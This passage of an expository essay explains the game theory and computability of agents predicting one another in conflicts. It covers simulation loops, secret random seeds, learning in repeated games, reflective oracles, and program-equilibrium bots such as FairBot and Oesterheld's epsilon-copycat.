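These worst-case theorems prove that some agents take a lot of computing power to predict, but they don't show that any particular opponent is one of them. The programs in the proofs are hard to predict because they are built to contradict other programs, and an army trying to hold a river has no need to behave like this.

The time hierarchy theorem also concerns predictors that must be right about every input. In a conflict, a predictor only has to be right about a single case, or at most a limited range of cases, so a shortcut that fails only in situations that never arise would still work.

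Legg's paper also limits how far its theorem applies to real agents. A predictor that always answers 0 will eventually learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated the beginning. One short predictor can even learn every sequence whose program, for all large enough n, takes fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps to reach the nth symbol. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps and uses the first one that matches the sequence so far.

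Any agent fast enough to take part in a war would probably fall within this class, so the predictor doesn't need a long program. But by the hundredth symbol, the method could require more than 10<sup>60</sup> steps, far too many to run. For practical agents, computing time is therefore a much more serious obstacle than the predictor's complexity.

Many problems in computer science are hard in the worst case but manageable in practice. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses the NP-complete problems, a large family that includes planning the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every case, but existing software can solve or closely approximate many of the cases people care about. The post also gives a reason for caution about AI agents. Programmers usually know how a well-designed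 program is supposed to work, but they mostly have to study neural networks by observing their inputs and outputs, so a network may have a useful shortcut that nobody can find.

It is also hard to prove that a particular agent has no shortcut, since the proof would have to rule out every faster program. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow describes the same difficulty in proving that NP-complete problems have no efficient solution, and writes that "we have no real way to understand computation."

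Researchers have sometimes wrongly assumed that no shortcut existed. Since 1999, many had relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, and the hypothesis holds that this time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with a faster algorithm. The time hierarchy theorem can't be refuted in the same way because it has been proved.

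A large general saving does exist for memory. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that a machine can simulate any computation of t steps on a multitape Turing machine using memory proportional to at most √(t log t). For a trillion steps, that is a few million units of memory, ignoring a constant factor. A simulator might need far less memory than the agent it simulates. But the method takes much longer than the original computation, so it doesn't help two sides that are short of time.

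### Secret seeds

An agent can make itself hard to predict with little extra computing. It can choose a short random number, called a seed, use a standard program to stretch it into a long series of numbers that look random, and base its choices on those numbers. Anyone who has the agent's code and seed can reproduce everything it does, using about as much computing power as the agent itself uses.

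An opponent may have the code but not the seed. A 256-bit seed has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. Until the agent uses the seed, more computing power doesn't help the opponent, because each value is equally likely. After the opponent has seen enough of the agent's choices, it could in principle test every seed against them, but there are far too many to try. Whether an opponent can predict the agent exactly therefore depends on what it knows as well as how fast it is.

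This protection relies on the assumption that no fast method can work out the seed from the choices. A computer can check a guessed seed quickly, so a relatively fast method would exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes a former US government cryptographer who says that almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory if P = NP, though not necessarily in practice. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP.

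Recent advances by AI have made some cryptographic assumptions look less secure. On 2 December 2026, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some systems in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had published a possible theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods for protecting data. Programmers can generate random-looking numbers without lattices, so this does not by itself expose secret seeds. An agent that doesn't want to rely on any such assumption can use a physical source of randomness, such as the quantum device Scriven suggested for avoiders.

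A secret seed prevents the opponent from predicting individual choices, but it doesn't necessarily hide the odds. Suppose a general calculates that it should guard the north pass 60% of the time, then uses the seed to make the final choice. A simulator without the seed can repeat the calculation once and learn the 60%. If the general uses random numbers throughout its reasoning, the simulator can run it many times with different seeds and estimate the odds from the results.

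To settle a conflict, the two sides need only the odds of winning, and in the dispute over a prize worth 100, their estimate can be off by up to ten percentage points. If A's true chance of winning is 0.6, A's share of wins in 100 simulated wars will be within ten points of that about 95% of the time. If the sides agree to give the whole prize to the winner of a simulated war, they need only one run. The simulator can choose new seeds for that run, so that A wins with the same probability as in a real war and neither side has to reveal its own seed.

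### Simulating both sides from outside

A third party that simulates the conflict has to run A, B and the physical events of the war. If neither side models the other and each needs 100 hours, their reasoning takes 200 hours of computing on similar hardware. If each side also models the other, and this takes half of the other side's total computing time, their reasoning takes 400 hours. The third party's own work adds to the total, but neither side has to simulate that work, so it doesn't create another loop.

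The third party can even simulate two equals whose models of each other would never be complete, because in a real war they would have to act at some point anyway. If each would stop after 150 hours, the third party runs each of them for 150 hours and uses whatever they have decided by then. This takes 300 hours of computing, plus the simulation of the battlefield. In general, running both sides takes about as much computing as they would use in the real war, plus any overhead. A single run therefore takes a finite amount of computing and gives a definite result, provided that the third party has both sides' code and gives them the same information and time limits as in reality.

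The simulation could still take too much computing power to be practical. If a war would last a year and the sides want a verdict within a week, the third party has to repeat all their thinking 52 times faster than they would, which might take more computing power than the two sides have together. A coarse forecast based on past results would take much less, but it would not reproduce their decisions.

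The loop returns if either side can simulate the third party. Suppose A bases its strategy on the verdict and tries to calculate it in advance. The third party then has to simulate A simulating the third party. If T<sub>S</sub> is the third party's total time and A repeats all its work at a cost of 1, then

T<sub>S</sub> = 100 + 100 + T<sub>S</sub>,

which has no solution. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?*, a paper about simulating the universe, distinguishes in the same way between simulation "from without" and "from within". As *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) explains, a computer that simulates a universe containing itself must also simulate its own simulation, and so on until it runs out of resources. A time limit on A would end the third party's calculation, as would a rule that nested simulations stop at random. Keeping the third party's program secret could prevent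 the loop from starting.

If A can read the verdict and still change its plans, the circularity returns however much computing power the third party has. Scriven considered a third party watching a predictor and an avoider, and argued that the avoider could falsify the third party's prediction too if it knew what the third party knew. But an avoider with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions. If there are only two passes, and the opponent predicts north while the third party predicts south, the avoider has to prove one of them right.

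## Can two equally capable agents learn to predict each other?

An agent can also try to predict an opponent without running its code. If the two have met many times, the agent can look for patterns in the opponent's past actions. The circularity remains, because the opponent is studying the agent too, and each changes its behaviour as it learns.

Game theorists study this question with repeated games, in which the same players play one small game repeatedly and see each other's moves. Some theorems show that rational players learn to predict each other, and others show that they can't. The theorems are compatible because they assume different things about what the players believe and what they are playing for.

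### Beliefs with a grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can learn to predict each other. Their players are Bayesian. Each initially assigns a probability to every strategy it thinks the opponent might use. After each round it raises the probabilities of the strategies that predicted the opponent's move well and lowers the others. It knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the opponent's, and always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

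The theorem also requires what Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. Each player's initial beliefs must give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent actually uses. If they do, the players' predictions become accurate, and their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

To see why a small probability is enough, suppose B's strategy involves no randomness and A initially gives it a probability of 1/1,000. A's forecast is a weighted average of all the strategies' predictions, so it must give at least 1/1,000 to the whole sequence of moves B makes, however long. Every round in which A thinks B equally likely to play heads or tails halves the probability of the sequence. Ten such rounds would reduce it to 1/1,024, which is too low, so A can be this uncertain in at most nine rounds.

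The guarantee may take effect very late. A common choice of initial probabilities gives 2<sup>−n</sup> to a strategy whose shortest program is n bits long, and A could then be guessing for up to n rounds. If that program is a million bits long, A might be guessing for a million rounds, far more than two real sides could ever have fought.

The grain of truth is easy to arrange in small examples. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players repeat this game, and each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close, then defect first. This is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's beliefs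 allow for what the other does. The players end up either cooperating forever or, from some round on, defecting forever.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that adding one strategy breaks this example. If the players also consider tit-for-tat possible (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move), their best responses are no longer among the strategies they consider.

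### Nachbar's objection

The economist John Nachbar argued in several papers from 1997 on that this difficulty is typical. To learn to predict each other, players need beliefs that include the opponent's strategy. But that strategy is a best response to the opponent's own beliefs, and best responses tend to be strategies that neither player's beliefs included.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate the objection with repeated matching pennies. Each player thinks only about the current round and believes that the other is tossing a coin whose fixed bias could be anything. Suppose A, the matcher, estimates after some rounds that B plays heads 52% of the time. If the break-even point is 50%, A then plays heads for certain. B reasons in the same way and also settles on one face, so each player expects a coin toss although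 the other has already decided. As their estimates change, they also switch between certain heads and certain tails, which a coin with a fixed bias would not do. Each has given the other's real strategy a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

A could try to repair its beliefs by adding B's real strategy to them. But this changes A's best response, so B has to add A's new strategy to its own beliefs, which changes B's best response too. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the repairs end only if the players start with a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set. Such a set is another fixed point, and finding a large one is known as the grain of truth problem. The set of all possible strategies is not a solution because it is too large to give every strategy a positive probability.

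### Prizes of unknown worth

Nachbar's objection applies to Bayesian players. Foster and Young prove a result that holds for any initial beliefs and any learning method, as long as the players are uncertain about each other's payoffs.

If the players in matching pennies are playing for a dollar, there is no difficulty. Both can work out the equilibrium, and each correctly predicts that the other will play heads with probability 1/2. Foster and Young replace the dollar with these prizes:

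| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A plays tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

The players meet once a day. Their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each prize. To begin with, suppose each cares only about the current day.

After ten days of matching pennies, B has alternated between tails and heads and seems due to play tails. But if A plays tails to match and B predicts this, B will play heads instead. No pair of definite choices is stable in this game, so both agents can predict well only if at least one chooses at random and the other knows it.

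A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are equally good. Suppose B values the chips at 1 and the coke at 2, and loses 2 by buying either the cone or the milkshake. If B thinks A will play heads with probability q, heads is worth (1 − q) − 2q = 1 − 3q to B, and tails is worth 2q − 2(1 − q) = 4q − 2. These are equal only if q is exactly 3/7, or about 0.4286. If B's forecast is 0.43, tails is better by 0.01 and B will certainly play tails.

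B's forecast on the eleventh day can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten days of play can go 4<sup>10</sup> ways, so B has at most about a million possible forecasts. These forecasts don't depend on B's own tastes, because A doesn't know those tastes and so B can't use them to predict what A will do. If B's tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so could its break-even point, and the chance that this point exactly equals one of a million forecasts is zero. The same is true on every other day, so the chance that B's forecast ever exactly equals its break-even point is also zero.

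The economist James Jordan first used this argument in 1993, for players who think only about the current round. The argument implies that neither player ever randomises, so every day at least one of them predicts badly.

Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might use promises and threats to sustain a predictable pattern. To rule this out, Foster and Young suppose that both players predict well for a long stretch of rounds. One player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and each can break even on average by tossing a fair coin, so neither can expect to do much better than break even. If one player were almost certain to play heads in some round, the other would foresee it and win that round, which would be much better than breaking even. Both must therefore randomise throughout the stretch. A player who does so must find playing heads in every round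 exactly as good as playing tails in every round, and payoffs that make this true again have probability zero.

The theorem covers two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives each available action a positive probability. Each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range once before play begins and revealed only to the player concerned. The players are perfectly rational, value the future less than the present, and learn only from the moves they see. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never comes close to equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of their predictions shrinks to zero, so occasional mistakes don't count as failure.

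Foster and Young also have a weaker result for every finite game. If the amounts added to the payoffs are normally distributed, learning has some chance of failing.

The theorem depends on the assumption of perfect rationality. A player who didn't mind losing 0.01 could choose at random when its forecast was 0.43, and the theorem doesn't rule out such players learning to predict each other. It also doesn't apply to agents that can read each other's code, because they could learn from more than past moves.

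An outside observer may find regularities that the players can't use. Suppose each player assumes that the other will keep playing heads as often as it has so far, and always picks the best response. In games like matching pennies, the long-run share of heads then approaches its value in the mixed equilibrium, although neither player randomizes. An observer could correctly forecast this average, but it would be a poor forecast of the next round, in which both players make definite choices. A simulator with both players' code could predict those choices exactly, as long as neither player sees the prediction.

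### An oracle that may answer at random

Researchers trying to solve the grain of truth problem returned to programs that predict other programs. Two programs that play matching pennies by running each other's code never finish, even with unlimited computing power.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) lets both programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The best-known kind, which solves the halting problem, wouldn't help here because it can only answer questions about ordinary programs, and these players consult an oracle.

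A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each question has the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M always stops and outputs 0 or 1. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

This exception is enough to handle the avoider program. Suppose the avoider queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false, as before. The oracle may answer at random only if the avoider outputs 1 exactly half the time, so it must answer yes with probability 1/2.

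The oracle has to be consistent about all programs at once, including programs that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues show that this is possible for a finite set of questions by treating them as a game in which each question has its own player, who answers yes or no. The payoff for no is p, and the average payoff for yes is the probability that M outputs 1, given how the other players answer. A player should therefore say yes if this probability is above p, no if it is below p, and either if the two are equal. These are the same rules the oracle must follow. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise, and the players' strategies in that equilibrium give the oracle's answers. A more general fixed-point argument covers infinitely many questions.

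The connection also works in the other direction, so that agents who consult a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium. Let u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>0</sub> be an agent's expected payoffs from its two possible actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>0</sub> + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. It is greater exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no.

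In matching pennies, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and suppose the mismatcher plays heads with probability q. Heads is then worth q to the matcher and tails 1 − q, so the formula gives q. The matcher is in effect asking whether the mismatcher is more likely to play heads than tails. The oracle is consistent only if both players play heads with probability 1/2, as in the equilibrium. The randomness in their choices comes from the oracle's answers.

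Fallenstein and colleagues also prove that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it. If a game has several equilibria, which one the agents play depends on the oracle.

### A set of strategies that contains its own best responses

These agents know each other's programs, so they have nothing to learn. Leike and colleagues use the same oracle for agents that start out ignorant of their opponents' strategies. Each agent considers every strategy that a program can carry out using one particular reflective oracle, including all ordinary computable strategies, such as tit-for-tat. Programs can be numbered, so an agent can give each one a positive probability.

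To solve the grain of truth problem, Leike and colleagues have to show that an agent's best response to these beliefs is also on the list. The agent's forecast averages over all the programs, but some of them run forever without choosing a move, and no ordinary program can identify and exclude all of those. The oracle divides the missing probability among the possible moves, so a program that consults the oracle can compute the whole forecast.

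The agent then has to choose the best action. A program can calculate the values of two actions to any desired accuracy, but if the values are exactly equal, it may never establish that they are. The agent avoids this problem by querying the oracle about which action is better, as in matching pennies, and the oracle may answer at random if there is a tie. The best response is therefore a program that consults the oracle, so it was on the list from the start. Each agent gives the others' strategies a positive probability, even though all the agents are equally powerful.

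Leike and colleagues concluded that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to these agents. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the proof was incomplete and supplied a full one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024). In a repeated game that the agents know, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. They don't have to know that their opponents are Bayesian, which Leike and colleagues had thought necessary in 2016. The new proofs also cover games in which players have more than two actions, and the available actions can differ between players.

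Learning is harder if the players don't know the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues describe two such players in a game of matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two rounds out of three, although it could win every round by always playing heads. The mismatcher could also do better by playing tails whenever the matcher is due to play heads. But each believes that any departure from its routine will probably bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither tries anything else or discovers its mistake. Both have a grain of truth in their beliefs and learn to predict what happens, yet they never approach an equilibrium.

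Thompson sampling gets around this by making the agents experiment. Each agent picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, favouring those it thinks more probable, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that agents using this method approach best responses in any computable game, even if they don't know at first that other players exist. The game can be a single endless sequence of moves instead of repeated rounds, with each player seeing only part of what happens, which describes a war better than a daily coin game does.

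But experiments can be disastrous in a war. Meulemans and colleagues note that an agent may disable itself by exploring, and that this is compatible with the guarantee. The guarantee still holds because every strategy is a best response once the agent's actions can't make a difference.

### Answers that settle without a signal

No program can do everything a reflective oracle does, but Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, but nothing indicates when it has settled.

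The halting problem is a simple example. A program can run another program and print "runs forever" after every step, changing to "stops" if the other program stops. Its answer changes at most once and is right in the end. But someone who has read "runs forever" a billion times still doesn't know whether the answer will change.

The program for a reflective oracle searches in stages. At stage k it considers the first k questions and rounds the oracle's probabilities to multiples of 1/2<sup>k</sup>. It tests each possible set of answers by running the programs in those questions for k steps, and rejects the set if the results contradict it. If a set passes, the search extends it to the next question with finer rounding. If no extension works, the search goes back and tries another set. Each stage has only finitely many sets to try, so the search returns to it only finitely often. The answer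 to each question therefore approaches a limit, and together these limits form a reflective oracle. But every answer is provisional, because a contradiction with an early answer might appear only after the programs have run for a billion steps.

Wyeth and colleagues extend this to their own results, including the strategies that use Thompson sampling. A conflict simulator that worked this way could print that A wins with probability 0.6. That figure might already be correct, or it might change to 0.3 after another year of computing, and the two sides could not know which when they divided the stakes. The theorem shows that a consistent prediction exists, but not how long it would take to compute.

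### Agents that also predict themselves

In these models, an agent predicts everything except its own actions. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their own actions. Each agent assigns probabilities to universes, which are programs that generate both its actions and its observations. If an opponent runs similar code, the agent can use what it knows about itself to predict the opponent.

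The paper gives these agents a new kind of oracle, the reflective universal inductor. It answers questions about a single forecast, which averages over all universes whose programs may consult the same oracle. The forecast therefore covers universes in which agents rely on the forecast itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists and that its forecast becomes accurate in every such universe.

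Unlike a reflective oracle, the inductor doesn't have to assign answers to programs that never produce one. But all the agents that use it must start with the same initial beliefs, and they can consult it only a limited number of times for each action, so they can't plan over an unlimited future. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents that predict themselves can also use ordinary reflective oracles, which don't have these limits.

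Agents of this kind don't necessarily reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. In the only Nash equilibrium, both defect. But an agent that sees its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too has a reason to cooperate. In a repeated version, Meulemans and colleagues find that the outcome can depend on the probability each agent initially assigns to the other making the same choice. The agents end up cooperating if this probability is above a threshold and defecting if it is below. Two pairs of agents could therefore have the same payoffs and eventually predict each other equally well, but reach opposite outcomes. A simulator would need to know the agents' initial beliefs to predict which outcome they reach.

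The paper also has a more discouraging result. If agents may be uncertain about their rewards, then for any set of strategies without randomness, there are beliefs that would keep the agents playing them forever. The two players stuck in their routines at matching pennies are one example. Predicting the other side accurately doesn't prevent this, because the mistaken beliefs are about actions that nobody takes.

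Meulemans and colleagues compare their oracle with the neural networks behind current language models. A network trained on records of agents that predict one another can forecast an agent's next move without simulating anyone, so it never enters an endless loop. The theorems don't guarantee that these forecasts will be accurate, because the proofs assume ideal reasoning, and how to train networks to approximate it is still an open problem.

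### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Nachbar's proof assumes that the set of strategies contains a deterministic substitute for every strategy that randomises. The substitute must always choose moves that the randomising strategy plays with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues use another relative of the avoider to show that their set doesn't meet this condition. This strategy contradicts the first program on the list in round 1, the second in round 2, and so on. It eventually contradicts every deterministic program on the list, so none of them can be its substitute.

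The disagreement with Foster and Young comes from the payoffs. Only finitely many histories are possible on any given day, so a player's possible forecasts can be put in a numbered list even if the game never ends. A continuous range contains too many numbers to list, so if a player's break-even point is drawn from one, the probability that it matches a forecast on the list is zero.

Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute. These payoffs can be listed too, so there are few enough break-even points for the forecasts to match them. The oracle fills in moves for the programs that never choose one, which lets it adjust the forecasts so that two actions are exactly equal in value. The players can then randomise, as the equilibrium requires.

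For software agents, computable payoffs are a mild assumption, because a program can only store numbers it can write down or calculate. The assumption that both sides in a conflict would consult the same oracle is much less plausible. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a shared culture or parts of a single mind.

Two agents that consult different oracles could end in disaster even if each oracle is consistent. Suppose two armies reach opposite ends of a narrow bridge. Each would most like to cross while the other waits, but would rather wait than meet the other in the middle. A crossing while B waits is an equilibrium, and so is B crossing while A waits, so there is a reflective oracle for each. If A consults the oracle on which A crosses, and B consults the oracle on which B crosses, each army expects the other to wait,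 and they meet on the bridge.

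## How can two programs simulate each other without an endless loop?

A reflective oracle would let two programs predict each other consistently, but nobody can build one. Programs on ordinary computers need another way to avoid the endless loop in which A simulates B simulating A. Game theorists and logicians have found several, mostly by studying one simple game in which both players would gain if they could rely on each other.

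### Programs that play the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two armies have agreed to a ceasefire. At the same moment, each must either keep it, which counts as cooperating, or launch a surprise attack, which counts as defecting. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

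Each army gains 1 by defecting and costs the other 2, so both attack and get 1 when both could have had 2.

In a program game, each side submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's source code before it moves. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one from each side, where no side can gain by submitting a different one. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the sides choose programs instead of moves.

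Program games are a fairly literal model of what could happen if developers published the code of AI systems that act for them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld, a computer scientist, says governments are partly transparent in a similar way because they have constitutions and stated policies, such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists. Researchers have begun to test language models in these games, for example in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

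A natural program to submit is a copycat, which finds out what the opponent would do against it and does the same:

```
simulated_move = run(opponent, against this_program)
play simulated_move
```

The copycat works well if A submits it and B's program doesn't simulate anyone. B gets 2 by submitting a program that cooperates and only 1 by submitting one that defects, so B has a reason to cooperate.

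If both sides submit copycats, however, each runs the other and no copy ever reaches its second line. The rules of the game therefore have to cover programs that never stop. Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always stop. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests treating a program that never stops as defecting. Under that rule, two copycats attack each other, although both sides meant them to keep the peace.

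### Comparing source code

Tennenholtz's own program avoids the loop by comparing the opponent's code with its own as text, rather than running it. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise, so two copies cooperate. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B can't gain by switching.

The same idea works in any game. Each program contains a plan that gives every side a strategy. It also contains a punishment for each side, which is whatever the others can do to keep that side's payoff as low as possible. The programs follow the plan if they are all identical, but if one is different, the others punish its owner. Tennenholtz proved that this can sustain any payoffs the sides could reach by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each side gets at least what it would get under punishment. Such results are called folk theorems. Earlier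 folk theorems covered repeated games, where players can punish each other in later rounds, but here the sides play only once.

The plan doesn't have to be fair. Oesterheld gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which one side always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, if A is the side that sometimes defects, A gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average and B gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. B has no reason to submit a different program, because A's program would then defect and B would get at most 1.

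Comparing code is also very fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two programs will defect against each other if a comment is added to one of them, or if one is written in Python and the other in C++. If two armies developed their software separately, their programs would not match unless they had first agreed on every character.

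Looser checks of a program's text are easy to cheat. Oesterheld recalls a tournament around 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

### Looking for a proof

A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can exploit it.

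When FairBot plays another FairBot, the two programs cooperate. This is hard to predict because each program seems to wait for the other to go first, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists about a version of this game, and all of them got the outcome wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because anyone who trusts the system believes the if-then statement for every P. But a system that could prove it for every P could also prove false statements such as 0 = 1, so a trustworthy system can prove it only for some.

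Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of P, so its proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove P. Both FairBots find this proof and cooperate.

The theorem itself depends on a sentence that refers to itself, much as the avoider program refers to its own code. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then P is true". The argument, all of which the system can carry out, goes like this:

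1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then also prove that S is provable, by checking the proof.
2. Putting S together with the fact that S is provable gives P, so P is provable.
3. The system has already proved that if P is provable, P is true. So P is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if S is provable, then P is true. This is exactly what S says, so the system has now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, P follows.

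Nothing in this argument runs FairBot. The proof is a shortcut, so there is no regress.

Barasz and colleagues prove that the two FairBots cooperate even if they aren't copies of each other. They can be written in different languages and, in many cases, use different proof systems.

Mutual defection would also have been consistent. If both programs defected, neither could find a proof that the other would cooperate, so each would defect as its rule requires. Both outcomes are fixed points in the earlier sense, and which one occurs depends on how the programs search. A program could instead look for a proof that its opponent will defect, defect if it finds one, and otherwise cooperate. Two copies of this program find a proof that they will defect, and therefore defect, even though the program seems more trusting than FairBot because it cooperates when in doubt. This happens because Löb's theorem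 applies in the same way whatever the moves are called, as Oesterheld explains on AXRP.

FairBot as described might search forever. Critch therefore limited the search to proofs shorter than some number of characters and proved a version of Löb's theorem that applies to this limited search. If the limits are too low, both programs defect, but once both limits are high enough, they cooperate, even if the limits differ. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) translates program games with limited proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

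FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever it did, so it gets 2 when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to avoid this. Before cooperating, PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

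The main practical problem is having to prove things about the opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network. A FairBot defects if it can't find a proof, so two networks that would otherwise have cooperated could both defect because neither could analyze the other well enough.

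### Cooperating now and then without looking

A neural network that is hard to understand may still be easy to run. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, went back to the copycat and added one line. With a small probability, written ε (epsilon), the program cooperates without looking at its opponent:

```
with probability ε: cooperate and stop
simulated_move = run(opponent, against this_program)
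play simulated_move
```

When two of these programs meet, A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, as before. But each copy has a chance of ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. The copy above it then cooperates too, and so on back up to the real programs, so both always cooperate.

The chance that the chain reaches at least k levels of simulation is (1 − ε)<sup>k</sup>. Adding these chances for every k gives the average number of levels:

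(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − ε)<sup>3</sup> + … = (1 − ε) / ε.

At ε = 0.01, this is 0.99/0.01, or 99 nested simulations on average. About half of all chains end before the 69th level, but roughly 1 in 150 reaches the 500th.

This also fits the earlier model of computing costs, in which two equals that fully simulated each other would never finish. If each side's own reasoning takes 100 hours and it simulates the other with probability 1 − ε, its expected total is

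T = 100 + (1 − ε)T, so T = 100/ε.

At ε = 0.01 that is 10,000 hours, which is finite but a hundred times the cost of the reasoning alone.

A larger ε makes the chain shorter but gives the opponent more free cooperation. Suppose B submits a program that cooperates with probability q when it faces A's. A's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and B's average payoff is

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

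If ε is below 1/2, B does best by choosing q = 1, which gives it a payoff of 2. A program that always defects would get only 1.02 at ε = 0.01. Even at ε = 0.4, with an average of just 1.5 simulations, B would have no reason to defect. If defecting against a cooperating opponent gave a higher payoff than it does here, ε would have to be smaller.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat. The copy that cooperates without looking is like a player in the first round of a repeated game, and each copy above it responds to the previous move. Many other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs in the same way if they respond only to the opponent's last move. Much of the computation is wasted because nearly all the levels just pass "cooperate" upwards. On AXRP, Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could detect this and skip to the result.

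Oesterheld's program can also reach mutual cooperation with some opponents of a different design. Suppose B's program cooperates if it can prove "if this program cooperates, so will the opponent". When A submits Oesterheld's program, the proof is easy, because A's program either cooperates outright or copies B's. B's program therefore cooperates, and so does A's.

Two programs that want opposite things can also stop. In matching pennies, let the matcher's program play heads with probability 0.01 and otherwise copy its simulated opponent. Let the mismatcher's program do the same, except that it reverses the simulated move. Both programs stop, and if m and w are their chances of playing heads, then

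m = 0.01 + 0.99w

w = 0.01 + 0.99(1 − m).

These give m ≈ 0.505 and w ≈ 0.500, almost the same as the equilibrium in which both players toss a fair coin. The mismatcher's program is a kind of avoider, and the loop that trapped the earlier avoider now produces definite odds. The matcher still wins only about half the time because the simulated opponent draws its random numbers separately from the real one, so their moves often differ.

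### Three or more sides

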